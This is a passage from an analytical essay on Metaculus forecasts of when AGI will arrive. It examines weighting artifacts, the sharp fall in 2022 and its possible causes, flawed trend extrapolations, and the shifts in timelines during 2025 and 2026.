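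**A small number of forecasters** can make the median jump. The Decoder counted 747 forecasters on the weak question in 2023, but only about 20 at the start. If the weighting rule that users quoted in 2021 already applied, the newest five of those 20 had more than half the weight, and one more person joining would have had 13%. With forecasts as spread out as in February 2021, that person could have moved the median about seven years later by putting all their probability on distant dates. Large steps up and down while the forecaster count is small are the sign of this problem. The 2050 reading from early 2020 therefore needs a wide margin of error.

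Years remaining fall by one each year even if nobody changes their mind. If a forecast went from 50 years in 2020 to five in 2025, the median date moved by 40 years, from 2070 to 2030, and the other five years of the fall were elapsed time. The effect is proportionally larger when the date is close. Between the end of October 2025 and 26 October 2026, the weak question's years remaining fell from 2.0 to a little under 0.9. The median date moved by six weeks, so almost all of the fall was elapsed time.

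Measuring forecasts in years remaining can also hide a move to a later date. 80,000 Hours noted in February 2026 that the median forecast for strong AGI had moved two years later over the previous year. Because a year had passed, the number of years remaining rose by only one.

### Checklist

- Write the question number beside every reading, and reject any that is older than the question.
- Find out whether the number is a median or a mean, which aggregate it comes from, and whether someone converted it from another question.
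- Trace a repeated claim to the earliest source that had access to the data, and count the copies as one piece of evidence.
- Compare every download with at least one saved page or dated remark from each year, especially on either side of a change in range or software.
- Check the scale before converting stored curves to dates.
- Note the forecaster count, and treat medians from the first months as rough.
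- Plot the median date as well as the years remaining.

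## The 2022 fall and the arguments built on it

The largest fall in the Metaculus record came in 2022. The weak question's median rose from 2032 in the second half of 2020 to 2047 by October 2021, then fell to October 2027 by December 2022. People soon cited the fall as evidence that AGI was only a year or two away, or that the forecasters were slow to accept the obvious. Both arguments depend on when the medians fell and why.

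### When the medians fell

About half of the weak question's fall happened in April 2022. The median had dropped from 2047 to about 2042 before that month. It was 30 January 2032 by 21 April and January 2029 by 19 June.

The diary on New Savanna has no entries between those two dates, but a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, helps fill the gap. Under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), he recalled mocking Metaculus on 18 April when its median fell by about five years, and again on 12 May when it fell by about as much. If he remembers correctly, the median briefly dropped below its June value and then rose again.

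ChatGPT had little effect on the weak question's median at first. The median was 2028 at the end of October. Bill Benzon, who kept the diary, checked it on 9 December, soon after the launch, and concluded that ChatGPT hadn't changed it much.

The median on the strong question followed a less direct path. A comment under *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (Gaensbauer, 2022) gives the April value, the thread under Jotto999's post gives two more, and the research group Epoch AI recorded another in October.

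| Date of reading | Strong question's median | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2022 | 2045 | Comment on Gaensbauer |
| July 2022 | 28 June 2036 | Comment on Jotto999 |
| September 2022 | 30 July 2043 | Comment on Jotto999 |
| 11 October 2022 | 2039 | Epoch AI |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2033 | Leong |

The median rose by seven years between July and September, during what people remember as a collapse. In April the quartiles were 2032 and 2067, so moving the median by seven years would have required a shift of about 13 percentage points of probability. A few dozen new forecasts could have caused that shift. The median later fell from 2040 to 2033 over the winter in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

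### New models or new forecasters

In an Astral Codex Ten post on 18 April 2022, Scott Alexander linked the weak question's drop to three releases: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper and model suggesting that AI developers could have been getting better results from the same computing power.

Alexander didn't find this fully convincing. The new models did not seem to be bigger advances than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and the past decade had produced four or five results as exciting. Yet this time the forecast had dropped from about 20 years away to about 10. Alexander also suggested that forecasters might have panicked. Early that month Yudkowsky had published a despairing post on LessWrong, which many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read. The post contained little new about timelines, so any effect on the median would have come from its emotional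 force.

The timing is a problem for the first explanation, as gwern noted. On Gabe M's plot of the strong question, in the comments on Leong's 2023 post, the turn appears to come around December 2021, before any of these releases. gwern wrote that several models could have explained a turn in February 2022 or later. Another commenter, dsj, thought the plot was too noisy to date the turn that precisely, since some forecasts made in early 2022 predicted later dates than some made in late 2021. dsj also suggested that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering, could explain the earlier date, since researchers were starting to notice it around then.

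The weak question's record is consistent with both views. Its median fell by about five years before April, which the April releases can't explain, and then by about ten years in April. The size of the earlier fall is uncertain, though, because the 2047 peak comes from a chart.

A change in who was forecasting could also have moved the median. In the comments on Leong's April 2022 post, Basil Halperin asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with shorter timelines had joined. Halperin pointed out that both would be equally informative in a real-money market, but that on Metaculus an influx of new forecasters might be "just" a composition effect. The number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. Another commenter counted about 60 new forecasters in the last few days.

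Under the e^√n weighting rule, the newest 70 of 354 forecasts have about 87% of the weight. If all 70 came from newcomers, their forecasts would have almost entirely determined the published median. Suppose the earlier forecasters gave a 40% chance to dates before 2036. The newcomers would have had to give those dates only about a 51% chance to bring the combined median to 2036, even if nobody else changed a forecast.

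This shows only what newcomers could have done. Existing forecasters who revise their answers also get more weight. If 70 of them had revised during the same month, and their forecasts were evenly mixed with those of the newcomers, the newcomers would have had only about half the weight. Some newcomers may also have copied the displayed median, which would have slowed the fall. Metaculus's downloads include the aggregate and the forecaster count but not each person's forecast, so they can't show how much the newcomers contributed to the fall.

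At least one existing forecaster made a large revision. In the thread under Jotto999's post, David Johnston described forecasting 2034 when the community forecast was 2042. Johnston's main doubt was whether anyone would bother to build one system that could both handle language and play games, as the weak question requires. In May, DeepMind's Gato did both, and Johnston moved the forecast to 2026.

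Johnston's reasoning was about the tasks listed in the question. A forecaster could accept all of it and still think AGI in the usual sense was as far away as before, so part of the 2022 fall may reflect news about the question's criteria.

The most likely explanation is that the releases in April and May started the main fall, and the weighting rule then made it larger and faster than the change in the whole crowd's opinion. How much newcomers contributed is unknown.

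### Extrapolating the fall

*When will a human level AI be built?*, an autumn 2022 article in the magazine Return, predicted AGI by 2025. It described its method as "looking at Metaculus trends and squinting". The median for "digital-only" AI was then 2028, and if the trend continued, it would reach 2025 by the year 2025. The article also said that the average Metaculus user knew less about AI and would be too conservative. It claimed that the median had "consistently trended downward", but the median had risen by about 15 years up to October 2021.

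Gabe M did something similar in March 2023, in the comments on Leong's post, by extending the straight-line fit that fell by 5.5 years per calendar year. If the forecast followed that line, the crowd would expect on 9 October 2025 that AGI would arrive that day.

Let s be the fall in years per year and T the date on which the line reaches the present. On an earlier date t, the line's median is:

M(t) = T + s × (T − t)

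For 24 March 2023, with dates written as decimals, this gives 2025.77 + 5.5 × (2025.77 − 2023.23), or about 2039.7. The real median was about 2033, so the line was almost seven years too late on the day its predictions were supposed to start. This happened because a single straight line had to fit both the rise in 2021 and the fall after it.

Correcting the starting point would have made the prediction even more extreme. If the median moves s years earlier each year, the years remaining fall by s + 1, because the calendar also moves forward one year. Ten years remaining, falling by 6.5 a year, would reach zero in about a year and a half, in autumn 2024.

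After gwern suggested allowing for a break in the trend, Gabe M fitted only the forecasts from 2022 onwards. That line fell by 16 years per year and reached the present on 31 October 2023. Its implied median for March 2023 is 2033.4, close to the real one. Its prediction still failed, almost two years sooner than the other line's.

The question was still open after both dates had passed. At the end of October 2025, three weeks after the first line's date for AGI, the strong median was June 2033. From March 2023 to December 2026, the median moved earlier by about 0.8 years per calendar year, far less than either line's slope.

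In the same thread, dsj had warned that the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance. dsj read the plot as one steep drop in early 2022, followed by a very noisy line that was flat or slowly falling. The swing from 2036 to 2043 that summer fits this description better than it fits a steady fall of 16 years per year.

Extrapolating a forecast is also odd, because people who trust the crowd should accept its date of 2033. Anyone who expects the date to keep moving in the same direction believes the forecasters are making a predictable mistake, and needs to explain why they haven't noticed it.

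### When predictable revision is a mistake

In the April 2022 tweet that Jotto999 quotes, Yudkowsky described watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" years after a better reasoner would have done so. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had published no scored forecasts that would allow a comparison. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, agreed that Yudkowsky lacked such a track record but thought his criticism was fair, since Gato only combined components that researchers had already published.

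The principle behind the criticism is conservation of expected evidence. A person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, on average, should therefore be more confident now. According to *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, this principle probably inspires the advice that people who keep revising in one direction should go straight to the end of the trend.

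But the principle is about the average change, so a forecast can still move in one direction for a long time. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, explains that such runs are common when the possible changes are lopsided, as in questions about whether something will happen by a deadline. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening this year, spread evenly. If it hasn't happened by the end of June, the chance for the rest of the year is about 5%. So the forecast will probably fall, but there is a small chance that the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100%, and the average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 10%.

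On the AGI questions, this effect pushes the median later as time passes without AGI. It can't explain the fall in 2022, and it explains only a little of the rise in 2021. If forecasters in February 2021 had given AGI a 3% chance of arriving by October, its failure to arrive would account for about 1.4 years of the 11-year rise in the weak median, based on the February quartiles.

Median dates can also drift earlier without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a forecaster puts 45% on 2030 and 55% on 2100, so the median is 2100. Next year's evidence will change the 45% to either 55% or 35%, with equal chances. The average is still 45%, as the principle requires. But the median will either jump to 2030 or stay at 2100, so on average it moves earlier.

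A fairer test of the crowd is to track its probability of AGI by a fixed date. Epoch AI's review puts the Metaculus probability of AGI by 2030 at 29% as of October 2022. By February 2025, with the strong median at April 2030, it was just under 50%. That is a big rise, but forecasters who make no predictable errors could have up to a 58% chance (29 divided by 50) of going from 29% to 50% at some point. If that chance were any higher, their average future probability would be above 29%. The rise is therefore not enough to show that the crowd made predictable errors.

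Repeatedly revising a forecast in the same direction is a sign of error when the evidence was foreseeable. Joe Carlsmith discusses people who become much more worried about AI each time a better model comes out. This makes sense only if they did not expect AI to improve so much so soon; otherwise they should have been worried already. A commenter on Leong's 2023 post defended people who updated late, arguing that the public release of the models was news to most people because earlier claims about AGI had sounded as breathless as cryptocurrency scams.

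Direct tests mildly favour Metaculus. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found slight momentum in Metaculus forecasts from one day to the next, and none over two days. Its author had little confidence that this result applies to any specific question, and daily changes reveal little about a trend that lasts for years.

Yudkowsky also wondered whether people would make saner predictions if asked what the forecast would be three years later. Metaculus had already asked something similar in question 4815. The crowd's median answer was about five years too late, even though the question stayed open until after most of the fall in April 2022.

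In the thread under Jotto999's post, the commenter artifex gave a simpler reason not to be impressed by Yudkowsky's foresight, which was that predicting a large move on such a volatile question takes little skill. artifex predicted with 80% confidence that the median timeline for general AI would shorten by five years at some point in the next three years, and with 85% confidence that it would lengthen by five. Both happened within months.

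### Fire alarms and other uses

In a 2023 post, Leong asked whether the new medians might be the "fire alarm" for AGI, an event that would make everyone accept that it is time to act. Yudkowsky had argued that no such alarm exists. Ben Pace answered that the medians obviously weren't one, as most governments did not know that Metaculus existed. Another commenter objected that an alarm keeps ringing even if everyone in the room is deaf. Pace replied that the analogy is about the effect on people's behaviour, and by that definition Pace was right. The medians were also a poor alarm because they mostly followed model releases that anyone could see.

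Leong posted the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the debate was about whether the forecasts were informative. Guy Raveh thought they were no more informative than flipping a coin to choose between two periods. Vasco Grilo supplied some evidence using Brier scores, on which lower is better. A year before resolution, the community prediction had scored 0.254 on AI questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 you would get by always answering 50%. This supports Raveh, but there were only 13 questions, and they were yes-or-no questions rather than questions about dates.

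In Metaculus's favour, Grilo noted that Epoch AI's review of AI timelines had given it a weight of 0.23, the second-highest among the judgement-based forecasts after the forecasting team Samotsvety's 0.40. The weights were the staff's subjective ratings, so they show that informed people took Metaculus seriously, not that it was accurate. Epoch AI cautioned that Metaculus's accuracy on long-term AI questions was unclear and that the forecasts combined in the review defined AGI differently. The forecasts also weren't fully independent, because Samotsvety had chosen its members partly for their results on Metaculus.

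The result also depended on when Epoch AI read the forecast. It used a median of 2039, but would have found 2036 in July or 2043 in September. In a simple weighted average of medians, that seven-year difference would change the result by about 1.6 years. This is only a rough guide, because Epoch AI averaged odds instead.

Some writers went further and presented the median as the date when machines would outperform people at every relevant task. The criteria are too narrow to support this, as Ryan Carey pointed out about the weak question in the comments on Leong's 2022 post. A year later, in the comments on Leong's forum post, David Mathers described the criteria of both questions as technical benchmarks that matter little in themselves. People presume that meeting these benchmarks goes along with having the abilities that would transform society, but that needs a separate argument.

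The forecasts were also hard to reconcile. One commenter on Leong's 2023 post found a Metaculus question on the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, with a median of 42.6 months (about three and a half years). The median dates for weak and strong AGI were then about eight years apart. A superintelligence should be able to pass the strong question's tests, so it is hard to see how it could arrive before strong AGI. The three questions had different criteria and probably different forecasters, and the gap between two median dates need not equal the median forecast of the gap. Still, the mismatch is large enough to suggest that many forecasters had not compared their answers across the questions.

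### The reversal in 2025

The strong median moved later in 2025. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), it went from July 2031 at the start of the year to November 2033 by January 2026. Longterm Wiki gives the same starting value but may have taken it from Wiblin, so the match doesn't confirm it. The saved page from February 2025 shows April 2030, which would make the move more than three and a half years. The time remaining until the median date also grew, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain the move.

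Wiblin attributes the change in mood mainly to disappointment with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many people had hoped that training these models on mathematics and coding would also make them good at messier tasks, such as organising an event, but this mostly didn't happen. More than two-thirds of the models' improvement seemed to come from giving them more time to think, and it would be too expensive to keep increasing that time at the same rate. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, also moved its forecast one to two years later after a correction to its model. Wiblin isn't confident that these are the real reasons.

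Timelines then shortened again. In July 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) pointed to a jump in the usefulness of coding agents around the end of 2025. Wiblin also withdrew much of the argument about cost, because a newer analysis had found that AI completed tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks got longer. He wrote that moods about AI had swung since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality".

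On 6 December 2026, the strong median on Metaculus was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. That was almost seven months earlier than the median on 26 October, and only eleven days later than the one saved in February 2025. Between February 2025 and December 2026, the median had moved more than three years later and then returned, while the time left until the forecast date had fallen from 5.1 to 3.4 years.
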